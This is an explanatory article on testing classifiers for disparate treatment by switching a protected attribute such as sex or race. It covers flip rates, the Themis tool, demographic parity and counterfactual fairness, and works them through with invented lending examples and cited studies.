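# Switching a protected attribute to test a classifier for disparate treatment

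## What does the test ask, and what is disparate treatment?

When a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, an auditor can test the software for sex discrimination by changing only the sex in her file from female to male and submitting it again. The auditor wants to know whether the software would have approved her had she been a man. Auditors who repeat this for every applicant in a dataset report the share whose decisions change. Researchers have run the test on software that makes lending, hiring and criminal-justice decisions, and more recently on language models.

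The bank's software is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "reject". Its developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. Training sets how much each feature of an application (income, debts, years in the job) counts towards the result. For a new applicant, the classifier computes a score and approves her if it is above the decision threshold. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, write this as h(x) = 1 if f(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise. Here x is the applicant's features, f(x) is her score, 1 is the favourable decision and the threshold is zero.

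Sex is the protected attribute in this example, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, as it does for race, religion and age. The auditor's change from female to male is a switch. If the switch changes the decision, that is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of tested people whose decisions flip. A switch does not always produce a flip. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and being a man adds 0.05 to anyone's score. A woman at 0.48 would then get a loan after the switch, while a woman at 0.20 would still be rejected, although the classifier marks both of them down by the same amount. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a flip rate of 8.0 percent on Adult, a standard research dataset of census records. Only 0.90 percent of the decisions were ones in which the person would have advanced but for the protected attributes.

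A classifier can infer an applicant's sex even if it is attribute-blind, meaning that it never receives that attribute, as many lenders would say of theirs. It can do so from proxies, which are features that carry information about the protected attribute, such as a first name or a postcode. Lohaus and colleagues found an example in networks that judge photographs of faces. They trained the networks to label men and women "attractive" at more nearly equal rates, without giving them the person's sex as an input. A simple second classifier could then predict the person's sex from the network's internal state with up to 98 percent accuracy, and its accuracy rose as the training pushed harder towards equal rates.

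### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Examples in the federal credit rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, include a lender that relaxes its credit standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant, and one that demands more paperwork from the minority applicant. Such treatment is illegal whether or not the lender consciously intends to discriminate, which matters for software because a classifier has no intentions. The lender has a defence if it had a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the difference and that reason is not a pretext.

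Much depends on who counts as "similarly situated". A guide for machine-learning researchers by the Stanford AI Lab says the phrase cannot be defined precisely because its meaning varies with the decision at issue. In its example, an employer has a rule of dismissing anyone charged with stealing company property. Dismissing a Black employee under that rule seems proper, unless White employees charged with the same offence were only suspended. The employees are comparable because they faced the same charge, so the difference in penalty needs an explanation.

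The guide also explains how a classifier without motives ends up doing something similar. In an extreme case, a bank predicts applicants' incomes knowing only their sex. If men earn more on average, ordinary training rewards the classifier for predicting the men's average for every man and the women's average for every woman, because those predictions have the smallest error.

A practice can have a disparate impact even if it treats everyone the same. This happens when the practice is neutral on its face, falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks a sufficient justification. For example, a lender might require every applicant to have spent two years with the same employer, and so reject more women than men. If the requirement does little to predict repayment, it is open to challenge.

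American credit law now treats disparate treatment and disparate impact differently. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the credit rule, though such claims remain available in employment and housing. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* dates the amended commentary from July 21, 2026. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a neutral criterion now breaks the credit rule only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to favour or disfavour a group. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the credit rule on October 29, as Rouzer (2026)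 announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. While that suit is pending, a lender's legal risk under the federal credit rule comes mostly from disparate treatment, which switching an attribute seems designed to detect.

### Comparing groups, comparing people, switching one person

An auditor could also compare the percentage of women the bank approves with the percentage of men, without changing individual files. If the two are equal, the classifier satisfies demographic parity, P(approve | woman) = P(approve | man). This comparison needs only a list of decisions and each person's group, and it reveals patterns that no single case would.

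Parity does not depend on who within each group gets the loan. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues give examples in which parity holds but individuals still fare badly. In one, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their later failure will justify excluding the group. In another, an organisation means no harm but knows only the habits of the majority, whose ablest people go into finance. The ablest people in the minority go into engineering, so when the organisation recruits from finance in both groups, it takes equal shares but gets the wrong minority candidates. Parity can also fail when sex plays no part in the decisions. A classifier that looks only at income will approve more men wherever men earn more, and switching the sex entry in the file would never change a decision.

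Dwork and colleagues instead proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of the task receive similar treatment. They measure how different two people are with a distance d(x, y), which runs from 0 for people alike in every relevant respect to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for x and y may differ by no more than d(x, y). For example, two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval chances of 60 and 70 percent, but not 60 and 75.

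This approach then depends on the distance, which specifies how alike any two applicants are. Someone has to define it, and the bank and the applicants may disagree about it. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they call justifying the assumption that such a distance is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

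At first sight, switching the attribute avoids this problem because it compares the applicant with herself. The second file copies everything from the first except the protected attribute, so nobody has to decide whether Ms A resembles Mr B closely enough. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) ask in *FlipTest* nearly the same question the auditor asked about the rejected woman: had this person been of a different protected status, would the model have treated them differently? The question appeals largely because it is close to the but-for test that American courts use.

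This test gives a narrower view than a comparison of group rates. Google's *Fairness*, a teaching module on fairness metrics, describes an admissions model that accepts qualified candidates from both groups at the same rate but rejects the best minority candidate while accepting a majority candidate with identical credentials. Comparing the two applications reveals this unequal treatment, which doesn't show up in the group rates. But finding and repairing a few such pairs may do little about a disadvantage that affects a whole subgroup, and Google recommends running both kinds of analysis where the data allow.

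### From résumés to classifiers

Social scientists were switching group membership to study discrimination long before they had classifiers to test. In American audit studies of hiring, researchers sent pairs of actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same jobs. They matched each pair on traits such as height, dialect and dress, and coached them for days. Critics objected that the two people still differed in many ways, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and might unintentionally produce the result the researchers expected. Since at least 1970, researchers in Britain had used a different design, sending written applications instead of actors.

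*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The two economists sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other half distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They chose the names using Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African-Americans but which many respondents did not identify as African-American.

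Résumés with White names received interview callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. An applicant with a White name could therefore expect one callback for about every ten applications, and an applicant with an African-American name one for about every fifteen. The estimated benefit of a White name was equal to that of eight more years of work experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. Higher-quality résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for African-American names, and the latter increase could easily be due to chance.

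Because chance decided which name went on which résumé, the name must account for the gap. But a name only suggests race, and some employers may not have noticed it. Bertrand and Mullainathan also checked whether employers might be reading social class from the names, and found little sign of it. The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers.

Another limit of the experiment, which does not apply to tests of classifiers, is that no employer saw the same résumé under two names. A recruiter who received identical applications from Emily and Lakisha would get suspicious, so each advertisement normally got four different résumés, two under White names and two under African-American ones. The effect of the name can therefore be measured only as a difference between averages over thousands of applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan also tallied the results by advertisement. 8.4 percent of employers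 favoured the White applicants, 3.5 percent favoured the African-American ones, and the remaining 88 percent treated the two equally, mostly by calling nobody. These figures are not the percentages of employers who discriminate, because an employer who called only Lakisha may have preferred her résumé.

An auditor can submit the same file to a classifier twice without the first submission affecting the second, and can run ten thousand such pairs in an afternoon. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that anyone with access to a screening algorithm can find out how its decision on any candidate would have differed had some feature been different, a question nobody can meaningfully put to a human recruiter. Mullainathan also co-wrote a study of a computer program under which Black patients received worse care than White ones. His New York Times essay *Biased Algorithms Are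 Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares that study with his earlier one on hiring discrimination.

The test requires the auditor to have access to the classifier, which a rejected applicant usually lacks if the bank owns it. It also assumes that the classifier gives the same file the same answer each time. Most loan-scoring models do, but language models often don't, so researchers now have to compare how often a language model's answer changes when the attribute is switched with how often it would change if the attribute made no difference. *Instability Floors* (2026) makes this comparison for clinical software agents.

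Deciding what to put in the second file is harder. A person's sex or race goes together with her first name, income, work history and where she lives, and changing a single entry leaves all of those as they were. Black and colleagues describe an invented hiring model that uses only hair length and years of experience. Both differ between the men and the women in the data, but there is no sex entry to change. To test what would have happened to "the same person in the other group", an auditor has to construct that person, and different constructions can give different flips.

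## How is the flip rate calculated when only the attribute is switched?

The simplest way to build the second file is to change the entry for sex and copy everything else, which makes it an attribute-only switch. Write x for everything in a person's file except the protected attribute, a for the attribute, and a′ for its value after the switch. The classifier's decision is h(x, a), again 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Over n people,

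flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ, aᵢ′)]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum counts the flips. The auditor runs the classifier twice per person and doesn't need to know how it works or which decisions were correct. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applies the same formula to language models.

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, calculated the flip rate for a classifier they had trained on the German Credit dataset, which contains the records of 1,000 loan applicants. For each applicant in their test set, they created an otherwise identical applicant of the opposite sex, and 8.8 percent received a different credit rating. The rate fell to zero when they retrained the classifier without the gender features, as it always does for an attribute-blind classifier. The dataset stores sex and marital status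 as a single entry, with one category for married or divorced women but separate ones for married men and divorced men. The classifier gave married men a slightly higher weight than these women and divorced men a lower one, so a woman's score could rise or fall depending on which male category she was switched to. Verma and Rubin don't specify which they chose.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank takes an applicant's income in thousands, adds 6 points for men, and approves anyone who reaches 50. Ten people apply.

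| Applicant | Income | Points | Decision | Points after switch | Decision after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 30 | 30 | reject | 36 | reject |
| Woman | 42 | 42 | reject | 48 | reject |
| Woman | 45 | 45 | reject | 51 | **approve** |
| Woman | 48 | 48 | reject | 54 | **approve** |
| Woman | 52 | 52 | approve | 58 | approve |
| Woman | 70 | 70 | approve | 76 | approve |
| Man | 38 | 44 | reject | 38 | reject |
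| Man | 46 | 52 | approve | 46 | **reject** |
| Man | 55 | 61 | approve | 55 | approve |
| Man | 80 | 86 | approve | 80 | approve |

Three of the ten decisions flip, so the flip rate is 30 percent. The bank approves 2 of the 6 women (33 percent) and 3 of the 4 men (75 percent). Flips occur only at incomes from 44 up to 50, where the six points change the decision.

Two of the flips turn a rejection into an approval and one turns an approval into a rejection. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and report a net rate of 10 percent. That figure is correct as the rise in total approvals if everyone changed sex (from five to six), but it understates how far the rule leans towards men. The women on 45 and 48 would gain by being men, and the man on 46 would lose by being a woman, so all three flips are in men's favour. To measure the lean, compare each person's decision as a man with the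 same person's decision as a woman:

- flips favouring men = share of people with h(x, man) = 1 and h(x, woman) = 0
- flips favouring women = share of people with h(x, man) = 0 and h(x, woman) = 1

The flip rate is the sum of these two shares, and the net rate is the first minus the second. Here the shares are 30 percent and zero, so both rates are 30 percent.

The flip rate and the net flip rate can be far apart. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four classifiers to predict reoffending and then switched each person's race. Among 14,801 predictions for Black people, a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) flipped 392, or 2.6 percent, and a linear discriminant classifier, which adds up weighted features, flipped 354, or 2.4 percent. Of the random forest's flips, 208 would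 have given the person a better prediction as a White person and 184 a worse one, a net of 24. With the linear discriminant classifier, all 354 would have received a worse prediction as White people, so being Black had improved their predictions.

Joshi checked the splits with McNemar's test, which uses only the decisions that flipped and measures whether they divide between the two directions more unevenly than coin tosses would. The random forest's split of 208 to 184 is well within what coin tosses produce, but a split of 354 to 0 is not. An auditor should report the total number of flips as well as the net because, as *Instability Floors* points out, a signed test can miss opposite effects that cancel across cases.

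### Themis

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that calculates the flip rate on applicants it generates. Its measure, the causal discrimination score, is the share of all possible inputs for which some change to the chosen attributes alters the output. If a program distinguishes four races, Themis tries the other three for each input, and the input counts if any of them changes the output.

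The user supplies the program, a list of its inputs with the values each can take, the attributes to test, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Inputs must fall into categories, so numbers such as income go in as bands. Themis then works as follows:

1. It picks a value at random for every input and runs the program.
2. It runs the program again on versions that differ only in the chosen attributes, and stops at the first one that gets a different answer.
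3. It records whether the input flipped, and repeats with a new random input.
4. After a minimum number of inputs, it calculates the margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the share that have flipped so far, r is the number of inputs tried, and z depends on the confidence level (2.58 for 99 percent).
5. It stops when the margin is smaller than the one the user set.

Sampling is necessary because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and about 4 × 10¹⁵. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, Themis's stopping rule ends sampling after about 260 inputs if 11 percent of them flip, and after 664 in the worst case, when half do.

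The stopping rule is unreliable when flips are rare. If no input has flipped by the time Themis reaches the minimum number of inputs, p is 0, the formula gives a margin of exactly 0, and Themis stops. With a minimum of 100 and a true flip rate of 1 percent, Themis would report a score of zero more than one time in three.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 programs that classified people by income or creditworthiness. Other researchers had designed twelve of these to avoid discrimination by race or sex. One, a decision tree trained on census records to avoid sex discrimination, scored 11.2 percent on sex and 77.2 percent on sex, marital status and race together. Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the programs designed for fairness did better than ordinary ones. These results are for research software of the 2010s.

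Some of the increase from 11.2 to 77.2 percent was unavoidable, because adding attributes can never lower the score. Any input that flips when only sex changes still counts when the tool may change sex, marital status and race, since it can still change sex alone. The three attributes scored 11.2, 36.1 and 36.6 percent separately, so the combined score had to be at least 36.6, apart from sampling error. It can also exceed the sum of the separate scores if some inputs flip only when two attributes change together. Sex and race together scored 52.5 percent, against a sum of 47.8, although a gap of that size is within the margin of error.

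Galhotra and colleagues used this property to run fewer tests. Once Themis finds that a program exceeds the user's threshold for one set of attributes, it can skip every larger set that contains that set. Together with a similar shortcut for group rates, this reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average.

The same property means that a long list of attributes, or an attribute with many values, will tend to produce a high score, especially if the decisions vary at random. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, calculated that if a system approved one case in ten at random, regardless of group, counting a flip whenever the decisions for any of six groups differed would give 2.6 times the rate of a comparison between two groups. They therefore report the flip rate of each group against a single baseline group, which is the formula at the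 start of this section with a′ held fixed.

### The flip rate and the gap between groups

Galhotra and colleagues also proved that the gap in approval rates between groups cannot exceed the causal score. The proof is short when there are two groups. Assume that the attribute is independent of everything else, so that each x is as common among men as among women. Themis's random inputs meet this condition because it draws sex without regard to the other entries. The approval rate for men is then the average of h(x, man) over all x, and the rate for women is the average of h(x, woman) over the same x. Subtracting them gives

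gap = average of [h(x, man) − h(x, woman)] = flips favouring men − flips favouring women

The gap is therefore the net rate, or the difference between the two shares. The flip rate is their sum, so the gap can't be larger than the flip rate.

In the bank example, the tester submits each of the ten incomes twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. The bank approves 7 of the 10 men and 4 of the 10 women. This 30-point gap equals the flip rate because every flip favours men.

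Flips in opposite directions offset each other in the gap between approval rates, but they all count toward the flip rate. Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Themis* with a small loan program. It rejects green and orange applicants who earn up to $50,000 and approves the rest. It rejects applicants of other races only if they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. If the three income bands are equally common, the program approves two thirds of every race, so the gap is zero. But race decides the outcome in the two lower bands, which contain two thirds of all inputs, and Themis measured a flip rate of 66.9 percent.

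The decision tree that its designers had trained to avoid sex discrimination showed a similar pattern. Themis estimated a gap between the sexes of 0.52 points and a flip rate of 11.27 percent. If both figures are right, about 5.9 percent of inputs flipped in favour of one sex and 5.4 percent in favour of the other. The training had nearly equalised the rates of favourable decisions, but switching sex still changed the decision for about one input in nine.

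A few of the programs appear to violate the theorem. One logistic regression on the credit data had a gap of 3.94 points and a flip rate of 2.41 percent, which is impossible over the full set of inputs. Both figures are estimates from samples, so sampling error probably explains the discrepancy.

The theorem fails on real populations because men and women don't have the same incomes, jobs or savings. Among the bank's ten applicants, the gap in approval rates is 42 percentage points and the flip rate is 30 percent. The gap reflects the men's higher incomes as well as the six points. Without the six points, the bank would still approve 2 of 4 men and 2 of 6 women, a gap of 17 percentage points, and no decisions would flip.

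The gap between groups and the flips can favour different groups. Joshi's linear discriminant classifier predicted that 38.9 percent of White people and 34.0 percent of Black people would not reoffend, a gap of 4.9 points in favour of White people. Switching race in either direction produced 619 flips, or 2.4 percent of all predictions, and every flip favoured Black people. Other features in the data must have lowered Black people's predicted rate of not reoffending by more than the race entry raised it.

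### Choosing whose cases to test

The rate also depends heavily on which people the auditor runs through the classifier. In the bank example, the rate was 30 percent for ten real applicants. If the auditor draws incomes uniformly at random between 0 and 100 thousand, only applicants with incomes between 44 and 50 thousand flip, which is 6 percent. If the range runs up to a million, the rate is 0.6 percent. The bank's rule is the same each time, but the real applicants flip more often because their incomes cluster near the threshold.

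*FairLay-ML* (Yu, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, tested 72 classifiers on both their training records and random inputs. The test on training records found no flips in 35 classifiers, while Themis, which used random inputs, found none in 50. Random inputs therefore missed flips that occurred among real people in at least 15 classifiers, and Yu concludes that uniform sampling is a poor model of the population.

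Themis's stopping rule may be part of the reason. Yu reports 50,000 random inputs per classifier, but some scores in the thesis, such as 0.009709 (1/103) and 0.01695 (1/59), cannot be shares of 50,000. At least some runs therefore seem to have ended after a hundred or so inputs, and a run that short can easily miss a rare flip whatever population it draws from.

Random inputs can also describe people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing some characteristics without others may produce unrealistic inputs. They define a separate measure, apparent discrimination, for tests restricted to a chosen population such as a bank's own customers, but they did not evaluate it. They argue for testing all inputs because testing only a restricted population may miss discrimination. That seems right for a developer who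 is looking for faults before release and can't be sure who will apply. But a regulator who wants to know how many of last year's applicants would have received a different answer needs to use those applicants, or a fair sample of them, as the denominator.

Many later tools have moved further from estimating a flip rate for a population. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey that shares its main title with Galhotra's paper, describes how developers turned from random generation, which can produce few flipping cases, to methods that search for them. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) reports that a search on credit data found 421 flipping cases when it started from training records and 310 when it started from random ones. Such tools typically report the share of generated cases that flip, which measures how well the search works. In *Causally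 Perturbed Fairness Testing*, six generators working on the same law-school data, with gender as the attribute, produced shares from 20 to 35 percent. Some developers now also try to make the generated people more realistic. *Latent Imitator* (2023) aims for cases that are likely to appear in the population, since those better reveal unfairness that real people would meet. But these cases still come from a search rather than a random draw, so the share that flips can't stand in for a flip rate among applicants.

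Even with real applicants, the auditor must decide whom to count. The bank example supports several figures:

| Cases in the denominator | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Women | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Men | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Rejected women | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The last row is the most useful to a woman the bank has turned down, since it gives the share of rejected women who would have got the loan if their recorded sex had been male. It is also the easiest figure to misreport as the bank's overall flip rate.

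Some audits switch the attribute in one direction only. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* gives everyone the favoured group's values and scores them again. In its test on COMPAS, a dataset of risk assessments of criminal defendants, the switch made every defendant White, and 2.7 percent of decisions flipped, practically all from unfavourable to favourable. White defendants counted in the total, although their decisions could not flip because the switch left their records unchanged. Black defendants were about 60 percent of the records, so roughly 4.4 percent of them received a worse rating because of race.

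On the Adult census dataset, the same paper's flip rate is 8.0 percent, and most of those flips (7.1 points) are approvals that became rejections, which is odd for a switch to favoured values. The audit overwrote sex, race and a marker for being over forty together, and at least one of the new values must have lowered many people's scores. Age is the most likely cause, because older workers tend to earn more and the classifier was predicting high income. Overwriting one attribute at a time would have shown which one was responsible.

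A one-direction audit of the bank would find the two women and miss the man on 46. An audit meant to find people who deserve a second look can leave him out, since he got a loan and has no complaint. But an audit of how far the bank relies on sex should include him, because the bank would have refused him a loan if he were a woman.

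## What else should change when the attribute is switched?

Suppose the bank drops the six extra points for men and approves anyone with an income of at least 50 thousand. Switching only the attribute then never changes a decision. But if employers pay women less than men for similar work, some of the women the bank rejects would have earned at least 50 thousand as men. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" and keeps the old income, that income still reflects the effect of being female.

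Copying can also produce a file that no real person would submit. Suppose a woman's application lists a degree from a women's college and a year of maternity leave. If only the attribute is switched, the application describes a man with that history. The classifier's training data contained nobody like him, so his score may be weak evidence of how the bank treats the men who do apply.

An auditor can leave proxies unchanged, overwrite them with values from the favoured group, or use a causal model to estimate what they would have been had the attribute been different. For the bank's ten applicants, the flip rate is 0 percent if income is left unchanged, 60 percent if it is overwritten and 40 percent if it is estimated with the causal model.

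### Leaving proxies alone

Switching only the attribute tests only whether the decision depends on the entry for sex, but it answers that question exactly. It requires no theory of how sex affects pay, and two auditors with the same files will get the same rate.

Switching only the protected attribute can give a misleading answer, though. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more because they have more accidents. The insurer can't observe aggression, but it can observe the colour of the car, and aggressive drivers tend to prefer red. Members of one race also tend to prefer red, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices on colour alone, it overcharges them without using race.

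Invented numbers can illustrate how the attribute-only switch works here. Let U be a driver's aggression, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and let X = U + 2A be the driver's taste for red cars. A driver of that race with U = 3 has X = 5. If he had the same aggression but were of a different race, X would be 3. The insurer might charge X ÷ 2, which ignores race, or X − 2A, which uses it.

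| Pricing rule | His price | Price if only race changes | Price if race and taste for red both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ÷ 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| X − 2A | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The attribute-only switch passes the rule that overcharges him and fails the rule that doesn't. The second rule uses race only to cancel its influence on the choice of car, which leaves aggression. Kusner and colleagues prove the general result for linear models of this kind: a regression on colour alone treats the races unequally, while an ordinary regression on colour and race together does not. (Whether an insurer could lawfully use race this way is a different matter.)

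### Overwriting them with the favoured group's values

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* divides features into merit features, such as education, which a fair system may use, and protected proxies, which it may not. The audit overwrites only the protected proxies.

On the Adult census data, however, that set held only the entries for sex, race and being over forty. Education, weekly hours and type of employer counted as merit and did not change. The audit's 8.0 percent is therefore an attribute-only flip rate for three attributes at once, and it excludes any effect of sex or race on education or working hours.

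The paper reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.963 as evidence that the method finds biased decisions. This is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped decision ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one when decisions are ranked by how far overwriting moved the classifier's score. But the same overwriting caused the flips and moved the scores, so the two are bound to agree closely. Ranking decisions by their nearness to the threshold alone scored 0.883. On the COMPAS data, where race was the only entry the audit overwrote, the method scored 1.000. To find out whether the method detects discrimination, a researcher would need a separate record of which applicants the classifier had wronged, perhaps from simulated data with bias planted in it.

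The method's explanations can also fail to account for the full change in score. One rejected applicant, a woman over forty from a racial minority, scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the favoured values. The explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5 out of 38.1. These figures come from a separate linear approximation of the classifier, so they need not add up to the real change.

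Reversing every flagged decision still left large gaps between the groups. Women had advanced at 7.8 percent of men's rate, and the correction raised this to 44.9 percent. For non-White people compared with White people, the figure rose from 38.6 to 58.2 percent. Both remain far below the 80 percent that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The paper attributes the rest of the gap to the merit features, which also differ between the groups.

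Overwriting more features soon makes the test unrealistic. The bank's male applicants earn 54.75 thousand on average. If the auditor gives all ten applicants that income, the bank approves everyone, including the woman on 30 thousand, and six decisions flip. There is little reason to think she would have earned 54.75 thousand as a man. Her income reflects her job, hours and skills as well as her sex, and overwriting it erases the effects of all four. The method is better suited to a feature with no legitimate bearing on the decision, such as a first name.

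### Recomputing them from a causal model

The remaining option is to change income by the amount that sex contributed to it and keep the rest. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature arises from other features and from background factors that nobody observed. For the bank, one equation will do. Let W be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let U be everything else that determines income, such as skill, hours and luck:

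income = U − 8W

The result depends on the assumption that a woman earns 8 thousand less than a man with the same background factors.

Kusner and colleagues calculate the counterfactual with a standard procedure in three steps, which for the woman on 45 thousand go as follows:

1. Abduction: work out the background factors from what the file shows. If 45 = U − 8, then U = 53.
2. Action: replace the person's value of the attribute with the other one. W becomes 0.
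3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same background factors. Her income as a man is 53 − 0 = 53 thousand.

The bank rejects 45 and approves 53, so its decision about her changes. The calculation works the same way for men, who lose 8 thousand when the auditor switches them.

| Applicant | Income | Decision | U | Income after switch | Decision after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 30 | reject | 38 | 38 | reject |
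| Woman | 42 | reject | 50 | 50 | **approve** |
| Woman | 45 | reject | 53 | 53 | **approve** |
| Woman | 48 | reject | 56 | 56 | **approve** |
| Woman | 52 | approve | 60 | 60 | approve |
| Woman | 70 | approve | 78 | 78 | approve |
| Man | 38 | reject | 38 | 30 | reject |
| Man | 46 | reject | 46 | 38 | reject |
| Man | 55 | approve | 55 | 47 | **reject** |
| Man | 80 | approve | 80 | 72 | approve |

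Four of ten decisions flip, a flip rate of 40 percent, and every flip favours men. The attribute-only flip rate for the same bank and people is zero.

A classifier has counterfactual fairness if this procedure never changes its decisions. In the notation of Kusner and colleagues, with h for the classifier, A for the protected attribute and X for the other features, the requirement is

P(h with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(h with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

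for every decision y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual features are x and a. The left side is the probability of decision y with her actual sex, and the right side is the probability after the auditor has switched her sex and recomputed whatever depends on it. The definition uses probabilities because a file often doesn't determine the background factors exactly. In the bank example it does, so counterfactual fairness there simply means a causal flip rate of zero.

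Kusner and colleagues also show how to build such a classifier using only features that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, and estimates of the background factors. For example, the bank could base its decisions on U instead of income, and would then approve the women who earn 42, 45 and 48 thousand.

A lender might well object that, on these assumptions, the women's employers caused the difference, and that a woman on 45 thousand has to repay her loan out of 45 thousand, whatever she would have earned as a man. Kusner and colleagues accept that, on their definition, even a perfect prediction of default is not a fair basis for the decision if sex affects the risk of default because women are penalised for something outside their control. They concede that banks may find this unfair, and suggest that lending on these terms could in time raise the share of women's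 businesses that succeed. Calculating flips cannot settle this disagreement, which is over who should bear the cost of the pay gap.

They tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. Their model has an unobserved factor, "knowledge", which affects all three results, while race and sex shift each result separately. They estimated the model from the survey, generated versions of the students with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing a student's race changed the predictions of a predictor that used race and sex. It also changed the predictions of one that used neither, though by less. Switching only the attribute would not have revealed this second effect. Changing sex made little difference to either predictor, because sex had little effect on grades or test scores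 in the fitted model.

Making the predictor fair in this sense reduced its accuracy somewhat. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for the predictor that used everything, 0.894 for the one without race and sex, and 0.929 for the fair predictor, which used only the estimated knowledge. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the fair predictor, since Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades are themselves biased. On the other hand, they tested the predictors assuming their own causal model was true.

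### Which links count as unfair

Full counterfactual fairness may go too far, because it treats every effect of sex as something to undo. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses this case at length. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

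If sex affected the choice of department, a full causal switch would change the department in each woman's file as well as her sex. Kusner and colleagues think this is unnecessary if the choice was the applicant's own. They define a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, in which the auditor lists the causal paths from sex to the decision that count as unfair. Features that lie only on acceptable paths keep their actual values, and the auditor recomputes the others. At Berkeley, each woman would keep her choice of department, and the auditor would test for any remaining effect of sex.

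In the bank example, suppose women earn 5 thousand less than men in the same job, and a further 3 thousand less because they more often work in lower-paid occupations. The flip rate then depends on which of these differences the auditor considers unfair.

| What the auditor counts as unfair | Income the switch adds or removes | Decisions that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither difference | 0 | none | 0% |
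| Lower pay in the same job | 5 thousand | women on 45 and 48 | 20% |
| Lower pay and lower-paid occupations | 8 thousand | women on 42, 45 and 48, man on 55 | 40% |

The first row is the attribute-only switch. An auditor who leaves every other feature unchanged in effect accepts all the ways the attribute can influence the decision through those features, whether or not they mean to.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the analyst choose which effects of a protected attribute to keep. It applies path-specific methods to a language model that writes profiles of imaginary job applicants. The analyst supplies an applicant's sex and age, and the model fills in education, employment and salary. In the paper's example, the analyst keeps any effect of sex that runs through education and removes the direct effects of sex on employment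 and salary. The paper uses the legal term "business necessity" for the effects the analyst keeps. However, if sex affects another variable that in turn affects education, the analyst has to keep the effects that run through that variable as well, or make stronger assumptions to estimate the permitted effects.

### What data cannot confirm

The 40 percent rate depends on the 8 thousand figure, which an auditor needs some basis for choosing. Among the ten applicants, the men average 54.75 thousand and the women 47.83 thousand, a difference of about 6.9 thousand. With that figure instead, the decision for the woman on 42 thousand no longer flips, and the rate falls to 30 percent. But the raw difference may not equal the effect of sex on income. If only unusually well-paid women apply to this bank, for instance, it will understate that effect.

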